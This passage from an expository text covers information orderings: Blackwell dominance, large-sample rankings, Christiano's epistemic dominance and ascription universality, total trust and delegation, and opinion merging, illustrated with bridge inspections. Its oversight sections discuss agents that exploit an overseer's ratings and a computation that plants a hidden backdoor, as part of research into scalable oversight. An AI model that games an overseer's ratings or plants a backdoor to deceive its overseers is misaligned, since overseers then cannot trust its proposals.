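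The first deputy's beliefs on such days must average 1/6. Since 1/6 is the lowest belief this deputy ever holds, the deputy must hold it on every such day. The chief is certain of a crack exactly when the first deputy is, so the chief is never certain of a crack on such days.

The second deputy's beliefs must average 5/6 on the inspector's other days. Since 5/6 is this deputy's highest belief, the deputy must hold it on every one of those days. The deputy's belief is 5/6 on no other days, so when the inspector's belief is 1/6, the second deputy's is 0 or 2/3. On the days when the deputy's belief is 2/3, the chief's beliefs must average 2/3. The chief's belief is always 0, 1/2 or 1, so on some of these days the chief is certain of a crack, which contradicts the previous paragraph.

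The general theorem uses a diagram of who ranks above whom, with a line between each party and those directly above it. If the diagram has no loops, then for any accuracies consistent with the ranking, there are signals such that every superior knows everything their subordinates know. If it has a loop, as when two deputies each link the same chief to the same inspector, then for some accuracies no such signals exist. The result is the same if "knows everything" is replaced with sufficiency or martingale dominance.

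A single chain of command is always safe in principle. But adding a second line of review can make it impossible for everyone above to have sufficient information about everyone below, even though each of them is better informed in Blackwell's sense.

### Signals that have no ranking

Many pairs of signals have no Blackwell ranking, particularly when there are more than two states. *Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) gives an unranked pair that looks as if it should have a ranking. In terms of the bridge, suppose the bearing is sound, cracked at the left end, or cracked at the right end. Each of two tilt gauges leans left or right.

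| State | First gauge leans left | Second gauge leans left |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50% | 50% |
| Crack at the left | 80% | 60% |
| Crack at the right | 20% | 27% (4/15) |

The first gauge seems better throughout. If the engineer could rule out any one of the three states, the first gauge would dominate the second on the remaining two. If she knew the bearing was either sound or cracked at the left, she could imitate the second gauge by reversing a third of the first gauge's readings. If she knew it was either sound or cracked at the right, she would reverse a ninth. But no single garbling of the first gauge's readings imitates the second gauge in all three states.

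The second gauge is better for deciding whether to close a bridge, if closing is worth 1 when there is a crack at either end and −1 when there is none. Suppose that of 120 bridges, 60 are sound, 30 have a crack at the left and 30 have one at the right. The first gauge leans right on 30 sound bridges and 30 cracked ones, and leans left on 30 of each, so it gives no information about whether there is a crack. The second gauge leans right on 30 sound bridges and 34 cracked ones, so closing the bridge whenever it leans right gains 4 in total. The first gauge is better for deciding which end of a cracked bearing to brace, with 48 correct answers out of 60 against the second gauge's 40.

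Blackwell dominance is therefore necessary for sufficiency but does not guarantee it. If the overseer's information does not dominate the agent's, there is some proposal for which she could learn from him, and she may be able to learn from him even if it does.

The failure is easier to see if each reading is plotted as a point. The first coordinate is how many times likelier the reading is under a left crack than under a sound bearing, and the second is the same ratio for a right crack. The first gauge's readings are at (1.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 1.6). Garbling can only average these points, so it can reach only the line between them. The second gauge's left reading is at (1.2, 0.53), which is off that line. Liu proves more generally that if an instrument has as many readings as there are states, and its points form a simplex (a triangle when there are three states), then it dominates another instrument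 exactly when all of the other's readings fall inside that simplex.

### Rankings on a coarse description

Johannes Rauh and his co-authors showed, in a paper on coarse-graining and the Blackwell order, that describing the state only as finely as an instrument responds to it can be unsafe.

Suppose a dye test gives an alarm on 20% of sound bearings and 80% of cracked ones, whichever end the crack is at. A camera never gives a false alarm, and it catches every crack at the left end and 60% of those at the right. If the two ends are equally likely to crack, the camera catches 80% of cracks overall. The camera dominates the dye test for detecting whether there is a crack, because the engineer can reproduce the dye test's accuracy by ignoring 5% of the camera's alarms and inventing an alarm on 20% of its quiet readings.

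The dye test can be more useful than the camera for some decisions, even though its result depends only on whether there is a crack and the camera is better at detecting one. Suppose that replacing only the right half of the bearing is worth 4 if the crack is in that half and −1 otherwise. Of 100 bridges, 50 are sound, 25 have a crack in the left half of the bearing, and 25 have one in the right half. Replacing the right half after each alarm gives the following results.

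| Instrument | Alarms: sound | Alarms: crack left | Alarms: crack right | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dye test | 10 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Camera | 0 | 25 | 15 | 35 |

In neither case would it pay to act on a quiet reading, so the dye test is the better instrument for this decision.

The two rankings do not contradict each other, because they cover different sets of decisions. The camera dominated only for decisions whose payoff depends just on whether there is a crack, and the replacement decision also depends on where the crack is. The camera's 80% figure was also an average over the two ends, so it does not help someone who cares about only one of them. An overseer can be misled in the same way if she validates her instruments on a simple pass-or-fail question and then relies on them for proposals that depend on finer detail.

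The same limits apply if we define knowledge so that one party knows more than another when its information serves a wider range of goals. Suppose a contractor has months of raw vibration recordings from the bridge that nobody has analyzed. Any conclusion that someone could compute from the recordings is a garbling of them, one that loses some detail but adds no randomness. The recordings therefore rank at least as high as the finding that the bearing has a crack, although only the finding can be used without further analysis. The order also covers every conceivable decision, so any fact is useful for some decision, even the location of pigeon nests on the bridge. The order cannot separate relevant information from irrelevant information until someone restricts the decisions that count.

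### Repeated observation

Two signals that can't be ranked on a single observation can sometimes be ranked when each party observes repeatedly. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2019) studies this for independent observations of the same unchanging state. It includes an example due to Azrieli, which can be adapted here to a choice between two ground tests. A scan is never wrong but comes back blank half the time, while a probe always gives an answer and is right 90% of the time. Someone who has to guess whether the ground is good, starting from even odds, will be right 75% of the time with one scan and 90% with one probe. Someone who will build only if the chance of good ground is above 0.95 can benefit from one scan but not from one probe, so neither test dominates the other when used once.

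After n scans, the ground is still unknown only if all n came back blank, and the chance of that halves with each scan. The chance of error with probes shrinks more slowly. Six scans dominate six probes, but seven scans do not dominate seven probes, because an odd number of probes cannot end in a tie, which makes the last reading more useful. Scans dominate again at eight, fail to at nine, and dominate at every number from ten onwards. The formal definition of dominance in large samples therefore requires that it hold for every n beyond some point.

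For two states, Mu and colleagues found the exact condition. It uses the *Rényi divergence*, a measure of how strongly a signal's readings separate the true state from the false one:

R(t) = 1/(t − 1) × log of the sum, over all readings x, of P(x | true state)^t × P(x | other state)^(1 − t).

The number t is positive and sets how much weight rare but very telling readings get. As t approaches 1, the formula approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence of n independent observations is n times that of one, so comparing two signals at a given t gives the same answer for every sample size. The theorem is that one signal dominates another in large samples exactly when its divergence is higher for both states and every t. It applies to pairs in which no reading settles the state and the strongest possible evidence in each direction differs between the signals. The dominating signal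 doesn't have to meet the first restriction, and the scan relies on this exception.

The divergences also imply that, for large samples, one 90% survey is worth between 2.6 and 5.9 independent 70% reports. The lower figure comes from the strongest evidence each can provide. A favorable survey multiplies the odds of good ground by 9 and a favorable report multiplies them by 7/3, so it takes about 2.6 favorable reports to match one favorable survey. In small samples, one survey dominates two independent reports, but three reports that agree move the odds further than any single survey can. So an engineer who is better informed than each of three contractors may not be better informed than the three together.

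Mu and colleagues also show that when neither of two signals ranks above the other, adding the same independent third signal to both can create a ranking. For the pairs the theorem covers, a suitable third signal exists exactly when one of the two has the higher divergences throughout.

The comparison so far is between each party's information used alone. Ten scans dominate ten probes, but on one site in 1,024 all ten scans come back blank. The engineer then has only her prior, and the contractor's ten probes would remove almost all of her uncertainty.

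For more than two states, Mu and colleagues conjectured a similar condition, with a separate exponent for each state in place of t and 1 − t. *Matrix majorization in large samples* (Farooq, Fritz and colleagues, 2023) proves a slightly different version for any finite number of states. In that version, one signal dominates another in large samples if all these generalized divergences, and certain limits of them, are strictly higher for the first. *Matrix Majorization in Large Samples with Varying Support Restrictions* (2024) extends the approach to signals for which some readings are impossible in some states.

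In September 2026 Liu showed that the original conjecture is false, using the pair of tilt gauges as a counterexample. The first gauge satisfies every condition in the conjecture, but n readings from it do not dominate n readings from the second, however large n is.

The proof uses the points from the earlier picture. For either reading of the first gauge, the product of the two coordinates is 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. Coordinates multiply as readings accumulate, so after n readings every possible record lies on the curve where the product is 0.64^n. The second gauge's left reading also has the product 0.64 (1.2 × 8/15), so a run of n left readings lies on the same curve. Because the curve bends, averaging different points on it always gives a point above it. A garbling could therefore produce the run of left readings only from a record of the first gauge at the same point. If such a record had m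 left readings, its first coordinate would have to satisfy 1.6^m × 0.4^(n − m) = 1.2^n. Multiplying both sides by 5^n gives 8^m × 2^(n − m) = 6^n. The left side is a power of 2 and the right side is divisible by 3, so no such record exists. Liu checked the counterexample in the proof assistant Lean.

So no matter how many readings the engineer takes with the first gauge, a contractor who takes as many with the second can tell her something that matters for at least one decision.

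The counterexample is consistent with the theorem of Farooq and colleagues because it depends on an exact tie in one of the limits they include. That limit is based on the reading that most favors a sound bearing over both kinds of crack. It equals the reading's probability under "sound" divided by the geometric mean of its probabilities under the two cracks, which is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 for both gauges. A little more random noise in the second gauge would break the tie, and the first gauge would then dominate the second in large samples.

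## Epistemic dominance and trust in experts

The comparisons so far assumed a judge who knows how both parties' evidence arises, including how often the survey and the contractor's report err on the same site. In practice, the person judging whether the overseer is better informed than the agent may know less than either of them. The agent may also be a computer program that has no observations of its own and has only worked something out from data the overseer also has. Christiano's 2019 post *Towards formalizing universality* proposes a definition that allows for both difficulties.

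### A definition relative to a viewpoint

No overseer can have a more accurate estimate of every quantity than another agent, because even true information moves some estimates the wrong way. If a bridge has a cracked bearing but its gauge is quiet, an engineer who has read the gauge will be further from the truth about repainting than a colleague who hasn't. This rules out the simplest definition of being better informed, which requires greater accuracy on every quantity. Comparing what the two parties know is no easier, because Christiano had no definition of knowledge or justified belief to use.

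He instead brings in a third party who does the judging. Let E1 be the overseer's estimates of every quantity, E2 the agent's, and E the judge's. Then E1 *epistemically dominates* E2 from the viewpoint of E if

E[X | Φ(E1, E2)] = E[E1[X] | Φ(E1, E2)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitable property Φ of the two sets of estimates.

X is any quantity that stays within fixed limits, such as the value of a repair. Φ is information about what the two parties think, for example that the engineer's estimate of X is about 0.9 and the contractor's about 0.7. The left side is the judge's estimate of X after learning Φ. The right side is what the judge then expects the overseer's estimate to be. If the two sides are always equal, nothing the judge could learn about the parties' opinions would lead the judge to expect the overseer's estimate to be too high or too low.

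Suppose the judge is a county commissioner who knows how the evidence for the footbridge arose, and X is 1 if the ground is good and 0 if it is bad. The commissioner learns that the engineer's estimate is 0.90 and the contractor's is 0.70. In version A, where the contractor has the clerk's copy, the commissioner's estimate is also 0.90. In version B, where the contractor has dug a test hole, the commissioner's estimate is 0.955, so the engineer does not dominate the contractor. A commissioner who had heard only the engineer's estimate would have agreed with her in both versions. If everyone shares a prior and X depends only on the state, sufficiency guarantees the equation.

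Taken literally, "every quantity" requires more than sufficiency, because it includes the contractor's own opinions. In version A, a commissioner who hears that the contractor's estimate is 0.70 can tell that the contractor's copy says "good". After a good survey, the engineer thinks this is only 75% likely. The equation therefore fails when X is what the copy says, although her ignorance of this does the county no harm. For oversight, we can restrict X to the values of the actions the agent might propose.

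The restriction to suitable properties prevents a paradox. Let X be 1 if the engineer's estimate of X is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Anyone who learns her exact estimate then knows X, and knows that she is wrong. Someone who learns only that her estimate is very close to one half cannot tell which side it is on, and may still expect her to be right on average. Christiano therefore requires Φ to be simple to state and, roughly, to concern a limited number of estimates at limited precision.

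*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) uses the same device for an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. It proves that, in the long run, the algorithm trusts its own later probabilities. Its present probability for a statement, conditional on its later probability exceeding p, is at least p, or very nearly. The condition "exceeds p" must take effect gradually over a small range, because the theorem would be false with a sharp cut-off.

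Dominance also depends on how each party reached its estimates. Two programs might give identical answers, one after a long calculation and the other because a programmer typed in a lucky guess. The judge can reasonably trust only the first.

### Ascribing beliefs to a computation

To apply the definition to machines, we need to say what their estimates are. Christiano asks the overseer questions in a fixed language, such as English, and takes its answers as its beliefs. This would misjudge someone who speaks only Spanish, or who lies, but an oversight scheme can only use what the overseer can say.

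The agent may act on information that it never states, so Christiano considers several ways of *ascribing* beliefs to it. One is to give it encoded questions and work out what beliefs would explain its answers. Another is to assume that it is pursuing a goal. If a chess program is trying to win, we may be able to infer from its moves that it treats a pawn as worth three tempi (a tempo is the advantage of one extra move). A third is to examine how its output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for some large number, and would have output 0 had the number been composite, then in a sense it knows that the number is prime. Christiano is not sure that the third method can be made precise, because it involves considering what would have happened if a mathematical fact had been different.

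These methods can ascribe different beliefs to the same program, and he does not choose between them. The overseer has to dominate the beliefs that any reasonable method would ascribe. A method is reasonable, roughly, if it does not itself do the hard work of arriving at those beliefs. For example, a method that factored the number and then ascribed knowledge of the factors to the program would not be reasonable.

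A commenter objected that a system's outputs do not determine its beliefs, any more than they determine its preferences, so whoever interprets the system is prescribing beliefs to it. The definition covers every reasonable interpretation, which weakens this objection because nobody has to find the right one. Fanciful interpretations are also harmless. In reply to a different comment, Christiano allows that one could ascribe to an addition program beliefs about which operations please God. Such beliefs would be easy to dominate, because nothing the program does makes them likely to be true. But he does not say exactly which methods of interpretation are reasonable, and he calls this the biggest source of informality in the definition.

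### What ascription universality demands

For any fixed overseer, some computation will be too sophisticated for it to oversee. Christiano therefore considers a family of overseers, A[C], whose resources grow with the complexity of the computation C they oversee. The family is *ascription universal* if A[C] epistemically dominates C for every C. He hopes A[C] needs to be only slightly more powerful than C, just as a universal computer can run any other computer's program with a modest slowdown. In the practical version, the overseer can also use C as a hint. For instance, if C trains a neural network, A[C] might be a debate before a human judge in which the debaters can inspect the network throughout its training.

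An overseer cannot meet this condition by ignoring every method that nobody understands, because the judge may still have reason to trust such a method. Christiano gives the example of a program that searches through many simple programs for one that labels a set of training pictures correctly, then uses it to label a new picture. The program it finds may respond to a curve that is common in pictures of dogs. People can expect the label to be right without knowing this, because the program has a good record. The overseer must therefore be able to work out everything that the program's methods imply about the new picture.

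Suppose the contractor has such a program for the bridge. It has learned to predict cracks from thousands of vibration recordings, and it flags this bearing. The engineer has the same recordings but sees nothing wrong in them. A commissioner who knows the program's track record will put the chance of a crack above the engineer's estimate, so the engineer does not dominate the program even though she has all of its data. Whether any overseer could achieve universality depends on what it can learn from such computations, which a later section discusses.

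If universality holds, the judge has no reason to expect the agent to trick the overseer. Suppose C designs a computer with a hidden backdoor, and we can ascribe to C the belief that the backdoor will work. If the overseer sees no danger, dominance means that a judge who knows what both believe will also expect none. C may still occasionally succeed through a lucky guess that the overseer had good reason to reject. Someone who searched through enough computations could find one that succeeds, so Christiano would apply the condition to the whole process, including the search.

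All of this concerns what the judge expects, and the judge could be mistaken. Christiano accepts this because the case for worrying about AI is also an argument about what to expect. If a method ensures that the argument no longer applies, it removes that reason for worry, although bad things may still happen.

### Viewpoints that know too much or too little

If the person assessing an overseer knows a fact that bears on X, the overseer has to know it as well. A debate that Christiano judges might be universal from his viewpoint, but a debate that Alice judges could be universal from his viewpoint only if he believed that she knew everything he knows. Similarly, engineers at Google might believe their system serves its users well, while users with different beliefs disagree.

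One commenter tried to remove this requirement. If the judge has just thought of a random number, no overseer can know it, and it seems unfair to count this against the overseer. The commenter suggested requiring only that, once the judge knows E1[X], also learning Φ would not change the judge's estimate of X. Christiano replied with an abstract counterexample, which we can restate for two building sites. The engineer knows that the ground is good at the north site and bad at the south site. The commissioner knows only that the county has chosen the north site, which the engineer has not heard. Let X be 1 if the ground at the chosen site is good. The engineer's estimate of X is one half, and hearing it tells the commissioner little. But if the commissioner also hears the engineer's estimate for the north site, she can conclude that X is 1. The repaired condition therefore fails too, because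 the engineer still doesn't know which site the county chose.

Judging from a less informed viewpoint would avoid the problem, and some designs require one. Christiano considers limiting what a human overseer can read, so that nobody can manipulate the overseer with a strange or very long message. The limit also prevents the overseer from learning things that can only be worked out from longer material. To call this overseer universal, we would need to judge from a viewpoint that lacks the same knowledge.

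A commenter objected that nobody has a reason to trust such a viewpoint over their own. Someone reasoning from it might conclude that the agent cannot trick the overseer only because they know too little to see the trick. Christiano replies with an analogy in which someone convinces you that you would expect good results from an AI system if you didn't know much chemistry. The system might still cause a chemical disaster that any chemist could have predicted, but he thinks you should be pretty happy overall and should not expect a safety problem. He concedes that needing such a statement looks like a defect in the definition, and he expects the definition to change before anyone relies on it this way.

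The footbridge example suggests that the reply works when the overseer allows for their own ignorance. Suppose the contractor has dug a test hole, but the commissioner is certain that the contractor has only the clerk's copy. From the commissioner's viewpoint, the engineer dominates the contractor, which is a mistake. Now suppose the commissioner thinks the contractor is equally likely to have the copy or the test hole. Given estimates of 0.90 and 0.70, the commissioner puts the chance of good ground at about 0.926. This is above the engineer's estimate, so she correctly does not count as dominant under the definition. A viewpoint based on little knowledge is therefore much safer if it allows for what it may be missing than if it is confidently wrong. Christiano's analogy is reassuring only if the person who knows little chemistry realizes that chemistry might matter.

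### Experts who are unsure of themselves

Philosophers have studied the closely related question of when a listener should defer to an expert whose opinion the listener does not yet know. The traditional answer is *reflection*, which means that if the listener learns that the expert's probabilities are ρ, the listener should adopt ρ. Dominance includes almost the same requirement. If Φ reports only the overseer's estimate of X, the equation implies that the judge should expect X to be about equal to that estimate.

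*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows where reflection fails. An expert is *modest* if they are not certain that they are the expert. Suppose that Ada and Ben are bridge inspectors, one has better judgement, and the listener thinks it equally likely to be either. "The expert" means whichever of them has better judgement. The numbers below come from an example in the paper.

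| Who is better | The expert's probability for Ada | The expert's probability for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If the listener learns that the expert gives Ada a probability of 0.9, the listener can infer that the expert is Ada. The listener then gives Ada a probability of 1, while reflection requires 0.9. The same conflict arises with any modest expert, because learning exactly what the expert thinks gives the listener information that the expert lacks.

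Yet the listener has every reason to defer here, because the expert's probabilities are closer to the truth than the listener's even odds, whoever the expert is. If each were offered a bet on who is better, with 1 to win or lose, the expert would always choose the right side and win 1, while the listener's expected winnings would be 0.

Under a popular repair, the listener should adopt the probabilities that the expert would have after learning who the expert is. This requirement is too weak. Suppose that the better of two inspectors always gives a probability of 0.8 to the other one being better. After learning who the expert is, this inspector would be certain of the right answer, so the example satisfies the repaired principle. But anyone who let this inspector bet for them on which of the two is better would lose every time.

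The principle that Dorst and colleagues defend is *total trust*. For every quantity X and every threshold t,

E[X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t,

where E is now the listener's estimate. The listener follows the expert across any threshold but does not have to land on the expert's exact number. In the inspector example, learning that the expert's probability for Ada is at least 0.9 raises the listener's to 1, which is above 0.9 as required. Every other quantity and threshold also passes.

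A listener can trust an expert about the probability of every event and still have reason to reject the expert's decisions. In another of their examples, there are three possible states, to which the listener gives probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. If the listener learns that the expert's probability for any event is at least some threshold, the listener's own probability for that event will be at least that threshold too. Now suppose a gamble pays 29 in the first state, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. The expert will value it at 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6, depending on the state, and so will always accept it. The listener values it at −0.26 and would rather refuse. Similarly, an overseer who has found an agent's probabilities for individual events trustworthy may still have good reason not to let it evaluate a whole project.

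### Trust, delegation and accuracy

Dorst and colleagues prove that three statements are equivalent:

- The listener totally trusts the expert.
- For every decision, the listener expects to do at least as well by letting the expert's probabilities decide as by choosing on the listener's own current ones.
- The listener expects the expert's estimate of every quantity to be at least as accurate as the listener's own, on every proper measure of accuracy.

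A measure is *proper* if people who want a good score do best by giving their real estimates.

Delegation requires total trust. Suppose total trust fails, so that when the expert's estimate of X is at least t, the listener expects X to be worth less than t. If the expert then chooses for the listener between X and a fixed sum just below t, the listener will expect X to be worth less than the fixed sum whenever the expert picks it. The listener would do better to take the fixed sum every time.

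Delegation is linked to accuracy because choosing estimates can be treated as a decision whose payoff is accuracy. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) gives a simpler and more direct proof of the link between trust and accuracy. The theorem requires the expert to do well on every proper measure of accuracy. Dorst and colleagues construct a listener who expects the expert to have a lower squared error on every event, but whose own probability for one outcome is only 0.8 after learning that the expert's is at least 0.9. So an agent's good average on a single accuracy score doesn't show that an overseer should let it decide everything.

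The proof covers only a finite number of possible states. Weatherson (2026) shows in *Deference and Infinite Frames* that the equivalence between trust and delegation can fail in both directions when there are infinitely many. In one example, someone flips a coin until it lands tails. The expert learns only that the number of flips is at least n, where n is in fact the exact total. Bet i pays 2^i if there are more than i flips, and nothing otherwise. Given what the expert knows, no bet has a higher expected payoff than bet n, but bet n pays nothing because there are exactly n flips. An expert who always picks bet n therefore wins nothing. The listener totally trusts the expert, but would do better to commit to any one bet in advance, since each has a positive expected payoff.

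The payoffs in this example have no upper limit, and such payoffs cause many other paradoxes. In Weatherson's second example, payoffs are bounded and the listener has only finitely many options. Delegation is always acceptable there, but total trust fails if the coin never lands tails, an event with probability zero. Neither example closely resembles a decision about a bridge. But Weatherson points out that an infinite model is sometimes the more natural idealization, as when a scientist treats a measurement as normally distributed.

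### Letting the agent decide and evaluating what it decides

Even an expert who is certain of her own opinions can deserve trust without reflection, if the listener relies on her for only one kind of question. *Local Trust*, a post based on the work of Dorst and colleagues, describes a weather forecaster who gives only four forecasts. Over 60 typical days, the listener expects the following record.

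| Forecast chance of rain | Days | Days with rain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 4 |
| 75% | 20 | 14 |
| 25% | 24 | 6 |
| 0% | 12 | 0 |

Without a forecast, the listener puts the chance of rain at 40%. A forecast of 75% moves the listener only to 70%, so reflection, which requires matching the forecast, fails. But it rains on 18 of the 24 days when the forecast is at least 75%, which is 75% of them. For each of the other thresholds, too, the share of rainy days among those with a forecast at or above the threshold is at least as high as the threshold itself. The listener does at least as well by letting the forecaster decide any bet on rain as by deciding it alone.

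Suppose covering fresh concrete costs the county 72 dollars and saves it 100 dollars if it rains. An engineer without a forecast would never cover the concrete, and so gain nothing. The forecaster would cover it on 24 days, spending 1,728 dollars to save 1,800, a gain of 72 dollars. An engineer who heard each forecast and corrected it would cover the concrete only on the 4 days when rain is certain, and gain 112 dollars.

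If the engineer must choose in advance between deciding without a forecast and letting the forecaster decide, she should let the forecaster decide. But on each of the 20 days with a forecast of 75%, an engineer who hears the forecast expects the cover to lose 2 dollars and can tell that buying it is a mistake. Whether to let an agent decide is therefore a different question from whether the overseer can evaluate the decision. The agent's judgement must be better than the overseer's unaided judgement to justify delegation, but the overseer can evaluate the decision only if the no-change condition holds.

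The answers can differ in either direction.

| Case | Would she do better to let him decide, if he wanted what she wants? | Can she evaluate his choice? |
|---|---|---|
| He has seen the bearing, and she has only the gauge | Yes: 11 per bridge instead of 7.2 | No |
| He has a clerk's copy of her survey | No: 0.675 per site instead of 0.775 | Yes |

Total trust in an overseer is too weak to justify using her estimates as a reward. Suppose the forecaster is the overseer and rates proposals to buy the cover. When she forecasts 75%, she rates the purchase at 3 dollars, although it is worth −2. An agent who knows her record can collect that rating 20 times in 60 days, while the county loses money each time. The equality in Christiano's definition rules this out, but it also excludes every modest overseer. Suppose Ada and Ben's employer used "the better inspector" as its overseer. A judge who learned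 that this inspector's probability for Ada was above 0.85 would be certain that the better inspector was Ada, and the equality would fail. It can therefore be sensible to want an overseer to decide even when she doesn't meet the definition.

### When the agent has other goals

The delegation theorem assumes that the expert uses the listener's values. If the contractor's fee depends on something other than those values, his knowledge of the bearing is no reason to let him choose. The no-change condition requires only that he want a high rating.

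Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, extend the theorem to agents whose goals may differ from the overseer's. They assume that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and goals, and that the range of possible actions is rich enough. Under these assumptions, the overseer should delegate every decision only if the agent shares every preference between actions that she would have after learning what it believes and wants. They describe this as near-perfect alignment.

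Delegating one particular decision requires much less than delegating every decision. Suppose the contractor has seen the bearing and wants what the county wants, except that he privately gains 10 from every replacement. If the bearing is sound, he values repainting at 10 and replacement at 5, so he repaints. If it has a crack, he replaces it. The county therefore averages the full 11 per bridge. If his private gain is 20, he replaces every bearing, and the county's average falls to −1, far below the 7.2 it would get from the engineer and her gauge. Delegating every decision is more demanding because even a gain of 1 would lead him to the wrong choice in some closer decision.

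An overseer can also be right to delegate while disagreeing with what the agent then does. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, the agent gives rain a probability of either 0.6 or 0.4, and the overseer thinks it is so underconfident that 0.6 means certain rain and 0.4 means none. She should let it decide any simple bet on rain, because she thinks its probability is always on the correct side of 0.5, while her own is exactly 0.5. But an agent at 0.6 will refuse a bet that costs 0.9 and pays 1 if it rains, and an overseer who learned the agent's probability would want to accept.

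## Different starting beliefs and the merging of opinions

The no-change condition guarantees that the agent has the right incentive only if the overseer and the agent share a prior, and often they don't. For example, a contractor who has spent twenty years building on rock expects good ground at the next site, while an engineer from a river county does not, even if both would interpret a survey of the site in the same way.

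### What the agent maximizes without a common prior

As before, the contractor wants the highest rating he can expect after seeing S. The engineer's rating of action a when her signal is o, E_overseer[f(a) | O = o], comes from her prior, but he judges how likely each o is with his own. He therefore maximizes

sum over o of E_overseer[f(a) | O = o] × P_agent(O = o | S).

Christiano obtains the same expression, writing E0 for the overseer's evidence and E1 for the agent's. If the no-change condition holds for the overseer's beliefs, the sum is the expected value of the action under one combined set of probabilities, which Christiano calls a *hybrid prior*. It uses the agent's beliefs for the probabilities of what the two parties observe, and the overseer's beliefs for the value of the action given those observations.

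In version A of the footbridge, the contractor has a clerk's copy of the engineer's survey. Suppose the engineer still thinks half of all sites have good ground, but the contractor thinks 80% do. The table gives the value of the risky design, which equals the chance of good ground.

| Clerk's copy | Value on the engineer's prior and the copy | Value on the contractor's prior and the copy | Rating the contractor expects |
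|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| bad | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

The expected rating lies between the two parties' estimates. Suppose the copy reads bad and the safe design is worth 0.55. The contractor privately prefers the risky design, but he expects it to be rated only 0.49, so he proposes the safe one, as the engineer would want. If the safe design were worth 0.40, he would propose the risky one, which is a mistake in the engineer's view.

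Christiano expects data to correct the agent's part of the hybrid prior, because that part consists of predictions about evidence that later arrives. The contractor expects 74% of surveys to read good, while the engineer expects 50%. After a few hundred sites, they can count how many did. The overseer's part is her own view of what actions are worth, which is what a rating should convey.

### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

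David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the main theorem on such corrections in 1962. Let Q be the engineer's probabilities for an endless sequence of observations, and P the contractor's. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Both people see the same data and update by Bayes's rule.
- Every event that has positive probability under Q also has positive probability under P. Mathematicians say that Q is *absolutely continuous* with respect to P.

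Let d_n be the largest difference, after n observations, between the probabilities that the two people give to any event in the sequence. By the theorem, d_n shrinks to zero with probability 1 according to Q, so the engineer is certain that the contractor's forecasts will come to match hers. He can be certain of it too only if she rules out nothing that he thinks possible. Q can also stand for the process that actually generates the data, in which case a contractor who rules out nothing that can happen will end up with the right forecasts.

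QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives a proof based on the likelihood ratio Z_n, which is the engineer's probability for the first n observations divided by the contractor's. Suppose they watch a coin that they know lands heads either 50% or 60% of the time. The engineer assigns probability 0.9 to the 60% rate, and the contractor assigns it 0.2. The engineer's probability of heads on the first toss is then 0.59 and the contractor's is 0.52, so the ratio becomes 1.13 after heads and 0.85 after tails. The average of these two values, weighted by the contractor's probabilities, is 1, the same as the ratio before the toss.

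A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. A martingale that cannot go below zero must settle at a limit. If it kept swinging between a low level and a high one, a gambler could profit by buying low and selling high, but nobody can expect a profit in a fair game. In the coin example, the ratio settles at 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 if the coin is the 60% one, and at 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 if it is the 50% one.

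The last step connects the ratio to the forecasts. Absolute continuity ensures that Z_n is the contractor's expectation, given the data so far, of the ratio's final value Z. The distance between the forecasts then works out as

d_n = E_P[ |Z − Z_n| given the first n observations ] / (2 Z_n).

As the ratio settles, the top of the fraction goes to zero. The engineer is certain that the bottom does not, since Z is positive under her probabilities. In the example, once the tosses leave almost no doubt that the coin is the 60% one, the ratio is close to 4.5 and further tosses will hardly move it. The two then nearly agree on the probability of every future sequence.

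The second assumption, absolute continuity, is necessary for the forecasts to merge in this sense. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved this in 1994, as Zaffora Blando recounts in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*. In QuantEcon's example of a complete failure to merge, one person is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and another is certain of 75%. Neither ever updates. One is sure that the long-run share of heads will be 30% and the other is sure that it won't, so d_n stays at 1.

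Merging can also be slow. QuantEcon simulates a skeptic who expects heads with probability 1/9 and an optimist who expects it with probability 8/9, neither of whom rules out any bias. After 600 tosses of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, their forecasts for the next toss differ by only about 0.01, but d_n is still 0.23. In a second simulation, with 80 coins whose biases were drawn from the skeptic's prior, d_n was below 0.30 for 14% of the coins after 500 tosses and for 68% after 2,000. Merging was slowest for coins that almost never landed heads, a kind of coin the optimist had thought extremely unlikely.

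### Forecasting only the next observation

The theorem covers events that no finite number of tosses can decide, such as whether the share of heads settles at exactly 65%, and agreement about these is hard to reach. Someone who spreads a prior smoothly over all biases gives probability zero to any exact figure, while the true process gives the right figure probability 1. The distance between that person's forecasts and the truth therefore stays at 1, even though their forecast for the next toss becomes arbitrarily accurate.

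Kalai and Lehrer were interested in players of a repeated game, who mostly need to predict each other's next moves, so they introduced *weak merging*, which requires agreement only about the next observation. A contractor who wants a high rating needs to predict the engineer's evidence on the next job, so weak merging is enough for the agent's part of the hybrid prior.

Absolute continuity is sufficient for weak merging but not necessary. We can see what weak merging does require by adding up the observer's forecasting errors. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a forecast for one observation is from the true probabilities. Its expected total over n observations equals the expected value of log(p/q), where p is the true probability of the whole record and q is the observer's probability of it. If the observer gave the true process a prior probability c > 0, then q is at least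 cp for every record. The expected total therefore never exceeds log(1/c), however large n is, so the individual errors must shrink to zero.

With a smooth prior, the total grows without limit, but slowly. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and an observer who began by thinking all biases equally likely, the total is about 2.8 after 1,000 tosses and 6.3 after a million. The average error per toss therefore goes to zero. *Compatible Measures and Merging* (Lehrer and Smorodinsky, 1996) studies a still weaker property, *almost weak merging*, which requires near-term forecasts to agree except at a share of times that shrinks to zero. Almost weak merging holds in many cases without absolute continuity.

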